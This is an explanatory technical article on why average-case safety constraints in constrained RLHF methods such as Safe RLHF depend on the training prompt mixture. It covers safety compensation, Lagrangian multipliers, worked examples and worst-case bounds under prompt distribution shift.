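# Why average-case safety guarantees depend on the training prompt distribution

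## What does an expected-cost constraint on a language model promise?

An average-case safety guarantee for a language model is a statement that the model's responses, averaged over some collection of prompts, are no more harmful than a chosen limit. Researchers aim for such guarantees by training a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below the limit. The developers choose the prompts for this average, and users may later send quite different ones. Whether the guarantee still holds for those users depends on what went into the average.

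### Prompts, policies and learned scores

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$, and training changes these probabilities.

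Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a policy to people's preferences. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) divide it into three phases in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on human-written answers to get a reference model. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives a response $y$ to prompt $x$ a higher score the more people like it. Most researchers assume that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a one-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time. In the last phase, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

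Like the reward model, a cost model $c(x,y)$ is a learned function of prompt and response. A higher score means a more harmful response.

Learned scores only approximate human judgement, so a policy trained hard enough to maximise one will find poor responses that score well. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that the reference model would rarely generate. A coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight.

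### How Safe RLHF arrives at an average

Ordinary RLHF combines everything people want into one reward, although helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two from the labelling stage onwards. Crowdworkers first marked each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The separation also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

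Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels matter because rankings fix only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the order unchanged. They added a term to the cost model's training loss that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which gives a limit on cost a meaning. In the three rounds of training, the cost models put 95.6, 84.5 and 85.9 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero.

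With the two models in hand, the researchers wrote down what they actually wanted:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\; \text{for all } x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training mixture, the distribution of prompts on which developers train the policy and compute its average cost. The condition on the right is a per-response constraint, which requires that no response the policy can give to any prompt in the mixture scores as unsafe.

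They did not train on this condition, because guaranteeing the safety of every possible response is "not straightforward using RL methods". Taken literally, it may be out of reach altogether. As Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, a language model of the usual design gives every available token a probability above zero, so some unsafe response always remains possible unless a filter removes it. Dai and colleagues put an average in its place:

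$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

In this expected-cost constraint, the number $d$ sets how far below zero the average score must lie. The limit, $-d$, was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds. Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of harmful responses. A stricter limit tends to lower that probability, but the inequality limits only the mean score, not the probability itself.

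### How the multiplier rises and falls

Gradient-based training improves a single score, and an inequality is not a score. The Lagrangian method gets round this by charging the policy a price for cost. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the left-hand side of the constraint, so that a positive $J_C$ means a violation. Training then looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right],$$

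where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size and a moving average of recent cost scores as the estimate of $J_C$. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the step size of the later rounds. If the average cost lies two points above the limit, $\lambda$ goes up to about 1.08, and it keeps climbing for as long as the violation lasts. If the average lies two points below the limit, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.92 and helpfulness regains some influence. Dai and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so reward and cost carry equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 3$ cost carries three quarters of the total.

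They compared this adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. With very low or very high values, training sacrificed one goal for the other. The moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

The mathematics of the multiplier also reveals how the training mixture reaches into the answer to a single prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, worked out the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ when the KL penalty is included:

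$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

They proved that the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, and that wherever the best multiplier is above zero, the average cost sits exactly at the limit. The optimal policy thus uses up its whole allowance of cost, because going lower would mean giving up reward. Their formula has a further consequence. The other prompts in the mixture affect the answer to $x$ only through $\lambda$, which is one number for all prompts. Suppose a developer adds a large batch of cooking questions with very low cost scores. The average falls, a smaller $\lambda$ is now enough to meet the limit, and the ideal policy becomes somewhat more permissive when someone asks for a poison, although nothing about that request has changed. (A real network shares parameters between prompts,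 so its behaviour would follow the formula only roughly.)

Training is not guaranteed to end at a policy that meets the limit. Li and colleagues give a simple two-player problem in which both sides update at the same time and the steps spiral away from the solution. Safe RLHF updates the policy and the multiplier in turn, so the example does not describe it exactly, but Li and colleagues note that standard methods of this family generally have guarantees only for the average over all the steps, not for the last step, which produces the model that developers release. Models produced during training may also break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw their baseline of this type cross the boundary repeatedly. A developer therefore has to measure the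 finished policy before claiming that it meets the constraint.

### The same objective in 2026

Three years after Safe RLHF, researchers still start from its limit on average cost. Li and colleagues describe a single framework that covers Safe RLHF and several of its successors, all of which set a threshold on an expected score. In their work on inference-time alignment, Chittepu and colleagues start explicitly from the Safe RLHF problem and move the multiplier from training to text generation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that limits on expected cost are a special case of a more general theory. For models that read images as well as text, Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, sets separate limits on the average rates of harmful help and needless refusals, each with its own multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*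 (2026) describes the Lagrangian approach as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

Critics of average-cost constraints also describe them as common. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, call a limit on average degradation "a standard approach" to preserving safety during fine-tuning, then argue for something stricter. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further and write that existing constrained methods focus only on expectations over the inputs. This slightly overstates the case, because *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* had proposed a constraint on the whole distribution of costs a few months earlier, but it accurately describes common research practice. Industry practice is harder to judge. Han trained a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest model in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments has 9 billion, and none of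 this work documents how the large AI companies train the models they sell.

### What follows when the constraint holds

The expectation in the constraint is really two averages, one inside the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big] \Big] \le -d.$$

The inner average is the mean cost of the responses that the policy would give if someone sent it the same prompt over and over. Safe RLHF estimated this from two sampled responses per prompt, at a temperature of 1.2, which makes token choice more random than the model's raw probabilities would. The outer average weights each prompt's mean cost by the prompt's share of the training mixture. If nine tenths of the mixture consists of everyday questions with a mean cost of −6 and one tenth consists of dangerous requests with a mean cost of −2, the result is −5.6. The policy and the cost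 model determine these mean costs, and whoever assembled the prompts determines the proportions.

Meeting the constraint guarantees only that, on prompts from a particular training mixture, a particular cost model gives the policy's responses a mean score at or below the limit.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe responses. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with a cost model. The policy they judged best had an average cost of −0.58, just within its limit of 0, with a spread of ±16.70. If the scores were roughly symmetric around their mean, nearly half of those responses would count as unsafe. Very safe responses to some prompts can offset unsafe responses to others in the average, an effect known here as safety compensation.

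Han's analysis shows the dependence on one cost model most clearly, because its cost is an estimated probability of harm and its limit is therefore a rate. Han proved that if the scorer's mean exceeds the true rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its bounds, the true rate settles at the limit minus $b$. With a limit of 10 percent, a scorer that understates harm by 5 points lets the true rate settle at 15 percent. A scorer that overstates the rate can make the limit impossible to meet. One of Han's scorers overstated refusals by 16 points against a limit of 10 percent, so no policy could satisfy the constraint and the multiplier kept climbing, even though an independent judge put refusals of harmless requests at only 2 percent. Correcting the scorer's level with labelled examples cut harmful responses on held-out prompts from 7.6 to 4.8 percent. However, Han fitted that correction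 on responses to training prompts, so it may not be accurate on other kinds of prompt.

In the inequality, $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the training mixture, and no term represents the deployment mixture, the distribution of prompts that users actually send. Dai and colleagues chose the training prompts themselves and changed the mix between rounds. Their headline result, a fall in harmful responses from 53.08 to 2.45 percent according to human labels, was measured separately from the constraint and is good evidence that the method worked on the prompts they tested. They also assembled the test prompts, using questions written for the 14 harm categories, open datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of deliberate attacks.

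Chittepu and colleagues' inference-time method sets $\lambda$ on a small calibration set, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones met in deployment. To reduce this risk, they suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher resulting values of $\lambda$, though they offer no theoretical analysis of this step. Resampling should help when the calibration set is small and its average noisy, but it cannot add kinds of prompts that the set never contained.

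## How can a model pass on average and stay unsafe on some prompts?

A policy can meet an expected-cost constraint and still give an unsafe answer. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a policy whose response to one prompt has a cost score of −10 and whose response to another scores +5. If the prompts are equally common, the mean is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second response is still unsafe according to the cost model. Peng and colleagues named this effect safety compensation.

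They call a policy "expected safe" if its mean cost is at or below zero, and "critically safe" if every response it can give to every prompt has a cost at or below zero. Critical safety is the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues first wrote down and then replaced with an average. Every critically safe policy is also expected safe, but an expected safe policy may not be critically safe, as in the two-prompt example.

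Something similar happens with real prompts. Peng and colleagues asked the model trained with Safe RLHF for good reasons to kill a person, and it replied that it could think of none and explained why killing is wrong. They also asked it why a prank video of someone snatching a police officer's gun and replacing it with a breadstick would get many views. They judged that answer unsafe because it did not warn that the prank was illegal and violent.

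### Why signed scores make the problem worse

When scores can be negative, a very safe response to one prompt can offset an unsafe response to another in the average. The actual harm is not offset, because firmly refusing one request does not help a person hurt by the answer to another.

A harm rate, the probability that a response is harmful, cannot go below zero, so safe responses cannot cancel out harmful ones. If a developer limits the average harm rate to 1 percent, at most one response in a hundred across the training mixture can be harmful. A limit of 0 on an average signed score, where positive means unsafe, does not cap the share of unsafe responses, because a very negative score can offset many positive ones. If one of 100 equally common prompts gets a response scored −100 and the other 99 get responses scored +1, the mean is −0.01, and the policy passes even though 99 percent of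 its responses are unsafe.

That example is extreme, but cost models trained in the usual way can give scores far below zero. Peng and colleagues model the safe/unsafe labels with the logistic function, so a response with score $c$ has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-c})$ of being labeled unsafe. A score of −10 corresponds to about 1 chance in 22,000, and a score of −20 to about 1 in 485 million. Both responses are equally safe for practical purposes, but the second offsets ten more points of cost on other prompts.

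The same conversion shows how misleading the mean can be. In the two-prompt example, the first response is almost certainly safe and the second has a 99.3 percent chance of an unsafe label, so the average chance is about 50 percent. Converting the mean score of −2.5 instead would suggest a chance below 8 percent. (The conversion is only approximate for real cost models, because harm rankings also shape their scores.)

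### How one multiplier links the prompts

The policy's responses have been fixed so far, so only the arithmetic of the average mattered. But the average also affects training, through the one multiplier that all prompts share.

To see how, assume a fully flexible policy, one that can have any distribution over responses on each prompt without affecting the others. Write $\mathcal{D}(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ in the training mixture and $\tau$ for the limit on average cost. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, training maximises

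$$\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]+\lambda\tau.$$

The share $\mathcal{D}(x)$ multiplies everything inside the bracket for prompt $x$. It affects how much the prompt counts in the total, but not which distribution makes its bracket largest, so each prompt can be optimized separately.

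The solution is the policy $\pi_\lambda$ from the previous section, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. Dividing by the sum of these products over all responses, $Z_\lambda(x)$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the bracket in terms of $\pi_\lambda$ and $Z_\lambda(x)$ gives

$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

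The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at that multiplier, whatever the training mixture.

The mixture comes in when the developer has to find the right $\lambda$. With the best policy in place, the whole objective becomes a function of one variable,

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big]+\lambda\tau,$$

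and the correct multiplier is the one that minimises it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derived a function of this form for any number of safety constraints, with one multiplier for each. Chittepu and colleagues showed that the slope of $g$ equals $\tau$ minus the policy's average cost. If the average cost is already within the limit at $\lambda=0$, the multiplier stays at zero, and the result is the same policy that training would produce with no safety constraint at all. Otherwise $\lambda$ rises until the average cost equals $\tau$.

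Chittepu and colleagues also worked out how quickly the average cost falls as $\lambda$ rises. The rate is the variance of the cost among the policy's responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. On a harmless question where every likely response has about the same low cost, this variance is close to zero, so changing $\lambda$ hardly affects the answers. These low costs still count toward the average, so harmless questions help determine $\lambda$ even though it mainly affects prompts where both safe and unsafe answers are likely.

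### A worked example

In this example, the prompts are a mixture of harmful and benign ones. On harmful prompts the policy can comply or refuse, and the reference model does each half the time. Complying has a reward of 2 and a cost of +1, while refusing has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Every response to a benign prompt has a cost of −1. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1 and the limit on average cost is 0.

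The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives odds of $e^{2-\lambda}$ to $e^{\lambda}$, or $e^{2-2\lambda}$ to 1, of complying with a harmful prompt. With $\lambda=0$ the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the policy complies 88 percent of the time and the mean cost on harmful prompts is 0.76. If harmful prompts make up a share $h$ of the mixture, the average cost over all prompts is $0.76h-(1-h)$, which is at or below zero when $h$ is under about 57 percent. Above that share, the multiplier has to rise until the average is zero, which happens when the probability of complying with a harmful prompt is $1/(2h)$.

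| Harmful share of the mixture | Multiplier λ | Compliance on harmful prompts | Average cost | Unsafe share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 88% | −0.65 | 18% |
| 57% | 0 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 62.5% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Each row describes the best policy for the same reward model, cost model and limit. If a developer starts with only harmful prompts and adds benign ones until they make up a fifth of the mixture, compliance on the harmful prompts rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. With enough benign prompts, the constraint has no effect on the policy.

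The last column shows why. Each response has a cost of either +1 or −1, so an average cost of zero means that half of all responses are unsafe, which is the most allowed. The policy reaches this limit in the last three rows. The fewer harmful prompts there are, the more often it can comply with each of them before reaching the limit.

The bottom row has no benign prompts, but the policy still complies half the time because its refusals of a harmful prompt offset its compliant answers to the same prompt. A constraint on each prompt's mean cost would also allow this. With the scores from the two-prompt example, −10 for a refusal and +5 for a compliant answer, even a policy that complied two thirds of the time would have a mean cost of zero on that prompt. Only a per-response constraint rules out this kind of offsetting.

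Limiting the average harm rate instead would fix part of the problem. Suppose complying with a harmful prompt counts as 1, every other response counts as 0, and the limit on the average is 10 percent. Benign prompts can no longer offset harmful responses, but they still lower the average. If all prompts are harmful, the policy may comply with 10 percent of them. If a fifth are harmful, it may comply with half of those. Once the harmful share drops below about 11 percent, the constraint again has no effect and compliance with harmful prompts returns to 88 percent.

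### How closely do trained models follow the formula?

Huang and colleagues tested how much a real network's shared parameters affect average safety. They sampled 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 prompts and used the formula to predict how much safer the model would become at different values of $\lambda$. They then fine-tuned the model at the values of $\lambda$ for eight safety targets. The measured improvements came close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their constraints.

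Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern without changing the model's weights. They had a 3-billion-parameter model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$. Their calculated multiplier, 0.6, was right at the boundary, since lower values broke the limit and higher ones met it but gave less helpful answers. Both experiments support the theory's account of the average, but neither tested its predictions for individual kinds of prompt, so the compliance figures in the worked example remain an idealisation.

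Lowering the multiplier $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.4 appears to have roughly doubled the share of unsafe responses in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With $\lambda=1$, the mean cost was −9.47 with a spread of ±12.41. If the spread is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, about 22 percent of those responses were unsafe. With $\lambda=0.4$, the policy only just met the limit, and nearly half of its responses were probably unsafe. Liu and colleagues still preferred the lower multiplier because it raised the mean reward from 2.90 to 4.26. An expected-cost constraint allows this choice because both policies meet the limit on average.

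### How far below zero should a harmless answer score?

In the worked example, every response to a benign prompt had a cost of −1. If that cost were −5 and everything else stayed the same, the benign prompts would keep the average below zero without any multiplier, even when 80 percent of prompts are harmful. Compliance on harmful prompts would rise from 62.5 percent back to 88 percent, although the responses to benign prompts would be no safer in reality.

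The training data give little evidence about whether −1 or −5 is right. Huang and colleagues point out that a safety score learned from rankings can contain an arbitrary shift for each prompt. The shift doesn't affect the best policy for that prompt at a given $\lambda$, because it cancels in the formula. But it changes the average safety score, and therefore the multiplier $\lambda$ that applies to every prompt.

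Safe/unsafe labels determine the sign of a response's score but are much less informative about its magnitude. Under the logistic loss, a safe response with a score of −5 incurs a loss of only about 0.007, so lowering the score to −10 hardly improves the fit to the labels.

Huang and colleagues avoid the shift by requiring the new policy's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference between the two scores. In the worked example, benign prompts would contribute nothing to this difference, because the policy's answers to them are no safer than the reference model's.

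The mixture still matters under this rule, but it has the opposite effect. Suppose the policy has to improve the average by 0.2 points. If all prompts are harmful, it may comply with up to 40 percent of them. If half are harmful, the whole improvement has to come from that half, so compliance on those prompts must fall to 30 percent. If a quarter are harmful, it must fall to 10 percent, and if less than a fifth are harmful, no policy can reach the margin. Huang and colleagues rightly describe the two forms of constraint as mathematically equivalent, since a developer can use the reference model's average to convert an absolute limit into a margin. But that average depends on the mixture, so the developer has to redo the conversion whenever the mixture changes.

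Averaging also allows safety compensation, where a large improvement on one prompt can outweigh a deterioration on another. Separate constraints for different types of harm would limit this. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) allows for several safety scores, each with its own threshold, so good scores on privacy could not make up for bad ones on violence. But each score is still an average over prompts, so a very safe answer to one question about violence could make up for an unsafe answer to another.

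Peng and colleagues also describe how scores far below zero can make a policy needlessly cautious. For example, two safe answers to the same question might be equally likely under the reference model. One is useful, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −3, and the other is a lecture, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −9. With $\beta=1$, the policy gives the lecture 27 percent of the time when $\lambda=0$ and 88 percent of the time when $\lambda=0.5$. The lecture is a worse answer for the user, and its extra six points below zero leave more room in the average for unsafe answers to other people.

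### What happened when training began from a safe average

Peng and colleagues tested what an expected-cost constraint does when the average cost is already low. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the model's average cost before training was above zero on the first, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. Because the model was the same each time, whether it started out "expected safe" depended entirely on the prompts.

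On the third set, nearly half of the model's initial responses were unsafe even though the average met the limit. Peng and colleagues ran Safe RLHF five times with different random seeds, and about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe towards the end of training. Their own method, which penalises every unsafe response regardless of the average, left only a few unsafe.

This is the most direct evidence for safety compensation in a trained model. The unsafe responses appeared on the training prompts, so a shift to new kinds of prompt cannot explain them. But the fall from nearly a half to a third suggests that Safe RLHF still penalized cost somewhat after the model passed on average, which the ideal solution would not do if the constraint had no effect. The settings that Peng and colleagues report for a second model, Llama3.2-3B, suggest one possible reason. They kept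 the multiplier at 1 or above in that run, so cost always had some influence.

They also tested finished policies on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that came out of the Safe RLHF project. For Alpaca-7B they used models that the developers of each method had released, and for Llama3.2-3B they did the training themselves. The second method in the comparison, SACPO, comes from Wachi and colleagues. It trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety, directly on ranked pairs of responses and without reinforcement learning. The February 2025 version of the paper gives these results:

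| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Responses that the cost model scores as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% |

(An earlier version gave −6.93 and 75.85 percent for SACPO on Alpaca-7B.)

Three of the four policies would easily meet an average limit of 0, yet between 9 and 23 percent of their responses are unsafe. Low scores on the safe responses offset the unsafe ones. For example, Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B has a mean score of −6.92. Its unsafe responses all score above zero, so the safe 77 percent must average below −9. The fourth policy would fail the limit even though more than half of its responses are safe, because the unsafe ones score high enough to push the average above 0.

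The figures for Alpaca-7B agree fairly well with an independent measurement. Liu and colleagues tested the same Safe RLHF model on different prompts and found a mean cost of −11.64 with a spread of ±10.14. If the costs follow a bell curve, about one response in eight would have a cost above zero, slightly more than the 9 percent that Peng and colleagues counted.

These results show that a policy can have a good average and still give a substantial number of unsafe answers. They are weaker evidence that averaging caused those answers. A policy might also fail on held-out prompts because training ended too early or because it did not generalise from its training prompts. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and testing, so a policy may have learned to satisfy that model in particular.

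They also used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rate the safety of each response from 0 to 10, and counted a response as safe if it scored above 5. They used 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and four other sets of 40 to 178 prompts each. They did not apply the cost model to the other four sets, because it may be inaccurate on prompts unlike its training data.

| Prompt set | Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B | SACPO, Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B | SACPO, Llama3.2-3B |
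|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 35.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 66.3% | 61.2% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| Controversial topics | 50.0% | 80.5% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 42.7% | 63.5% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Physical safety | 22.0% | 33.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

On the familiar prompts, GPT-4o judged fewer responses safe than the cost model did in every case, but the differences between prompt sets are much larger than those between the two judges. Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B gave safe answers to 81 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but 22 percent of the physical safety prompts, which contain dangerous instructions that anyone with common sense would reject. Some of this difference may reflect how strictly GPT-4o judged the physical safety set. The smallest set has only 40 prompts, so its percentages are imprecise.

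The choice of prompts can change which policy looks safer. For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF does better than SACPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and worse on hate speech. In a test combining only these two sets, Safe RLHF would look safer on average if more than about 63 percent of the prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and SACPO would otherwise.

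## How much worse can harm get when the prompts change?

Changing the mixture of prompts can multiply a model's average harm many times, even if the model stays the same. Let $p(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the training mixture (the $\mathcal{D}(x)$ of the previous section), $q(x)$ its share in the deployment mixture, and $c(x)$ the fixed policy's harm rate on $x$. Harm rates lie between 0 and 1, unlike the signed scores of Safe RLHF, and several results below depend on these bounds.

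Only the prompts' shares change here. The distribution over responses to each prompt stays the same, and so does $c(x)$. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The assumption favors the developer, because editing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) or the sampling temperature could change the harm rates themselves, and then none of the bounds would apply.

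### One policy, two mixtures

Suppose a policy receives benign prompts, plainly harmful requests, and harmful requests disguised as innocent ones. It refuses most of the plainly harmful requests but often complies with the disguised ones. The developer requires an average harm rate of at most 1 percent.

| Kind of prompt | Harm rate | Share in training | Share in deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
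| Benign | 0.1% | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Plainly harmful | 2% | 9% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Disguised harmful | 40% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| **Average harm rate** | | **0.67%** | **20.2%** | |

The policy meets the limit in training but exceeds it twentyfold in deployment. Disguised attacks would rarely make up half of a public service's prompts, but they could easily make up half of a single determined user's prompts.

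The last column gives the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times more common a prompt is in deployment than in training. It turns the new average into a reweighted version of the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,c(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,c(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\,c(x)].$$

*Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) uses the same identity to calculate the expected loss from a decision if the assumed probabilities were wrong. The ratios of deployment frequency to training frequency always average to 1 over the training mixture, so some prompts can become more common only if others become rarer. In the example, the disguised prompts contributed 0.4 percentage points of harm in training, and with a ratio of 50 they contribute 20 points in deployment. The other two kinds of prompt together contribute less than a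 quarter of a point in deployment.

A developer who knew every harm rate and the whole deployment mixture could calculate the average harm rate in deployment. Usually the developer knows little beyond the training average, so it is useful to work out how much that number alone implies about the deployment rate.

### What the average implies about one kind of prompt

Harm rates are never negative, so no single term in the training average can be larger than the whole sum. If the average is at most $\tau$, then $p(x)\,c(x)\le\tau$, and therefore

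$$c(x)\le\frac{\tau}{p(x)}.$$

The same bound applies to a kind of prompt if we replace $p(x)$ with that kind's share of the mixture. Limiting the average harm rate to 1 percent therefore guarantees a rate of at most 1.1 percent on the benign prompts and 11 percent on the plainly harmful ones. For the disguised prompts the bound is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Using the measured average of 0.67 percent only lowers that bound to 67 percent.

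A limit on the average harm rate restricts the harm rate on one kind of prompt only if that kind's share of the prompt mixture is larger than the limit. A single prompt that makes up one hundred-thousandth of the mixture could get a harmful response every time and add only 0.001 percentage points to the average.

### Multiplying by the largest density ratio

The simplest bound on the deployment average replaces every density ratio with the largest one, $W$:

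$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\,c(x)]\le W\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c(x)]\le W\tau.$$

In the example, $W$ is 50, so the measured average gives a bound of 33.5 percent, and the 1 percent limit alone gives a bound of 50 percent. The true figure is 20.2 percent. The 33.5 percent bound is too high because it multiplies all the harm by 50, including the harm from benign prompts, even though those prompts became rarer. It would be exact if all the harm in training had come from the prompts whose share grew the most.

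A developer can use this bound without knowing which prompts are dangerous, and can also use it to calculate how low harm must be in training to meet a limit in deployment. If some prompts may become up to 50 times more common in deployment, keeping average harm in training at or below 0.02 percent guarantees at most 1 percent harm in deployment.

### The exact worst case is a tail average

Suppose the developer cannot predict the deployment mixture but assumes that no prompt will become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in training. The most harmful mixture under this assumption comes from multiplying the prompts' training shares by $1/\alpha$, starting with the highest harm rates and stopping when the new shares add up to one. This mixture contains only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training mixture. Its average harm is the tail average, also called conditional value at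 risk (CVaR).

A short argument shows that no other mixture can do worse. Pick any number $\eta$ as a threshold, and write $(z)_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w\,c]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_p[w\,(c-\eta)]\le\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(c-\eta)_+\big].$$

The first step works because the ratios average to 1. The second drops the prompts whose harm rate is below the threshold and gives all the others the largest weight allowed. The two sides are equal for the mixture constructed above if $\eta$ is the harm rate at the edge of the worst share. So

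$$\max_{q\,\le\,p/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_q[c]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(c-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}=\text{average of } c \text{ over the worst share } \alpha.$$

For a largest ratio of 50, $\alpha$ is 2 percent. The worst 2 percent of the training mixture contains all the disguised prompts and an equal number of plainly harmful ones, so the tail average is 21 percent, halfway between 40 and 2 percent. The formula gives the same answer with $\eta$ at 2 percent: $0.02+50\times0.01\times0.38=0.21$. The actual deployment mixture, at 20.2 percent, is close to this worst case.

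| Largest density ratio | Worst share of training prompts | Ratio times average | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 33.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 67% | 40% |

Beyond a ratio of 100 the exact worst case stays at 40 percent, because no kind of prompt has a higher harm rate.

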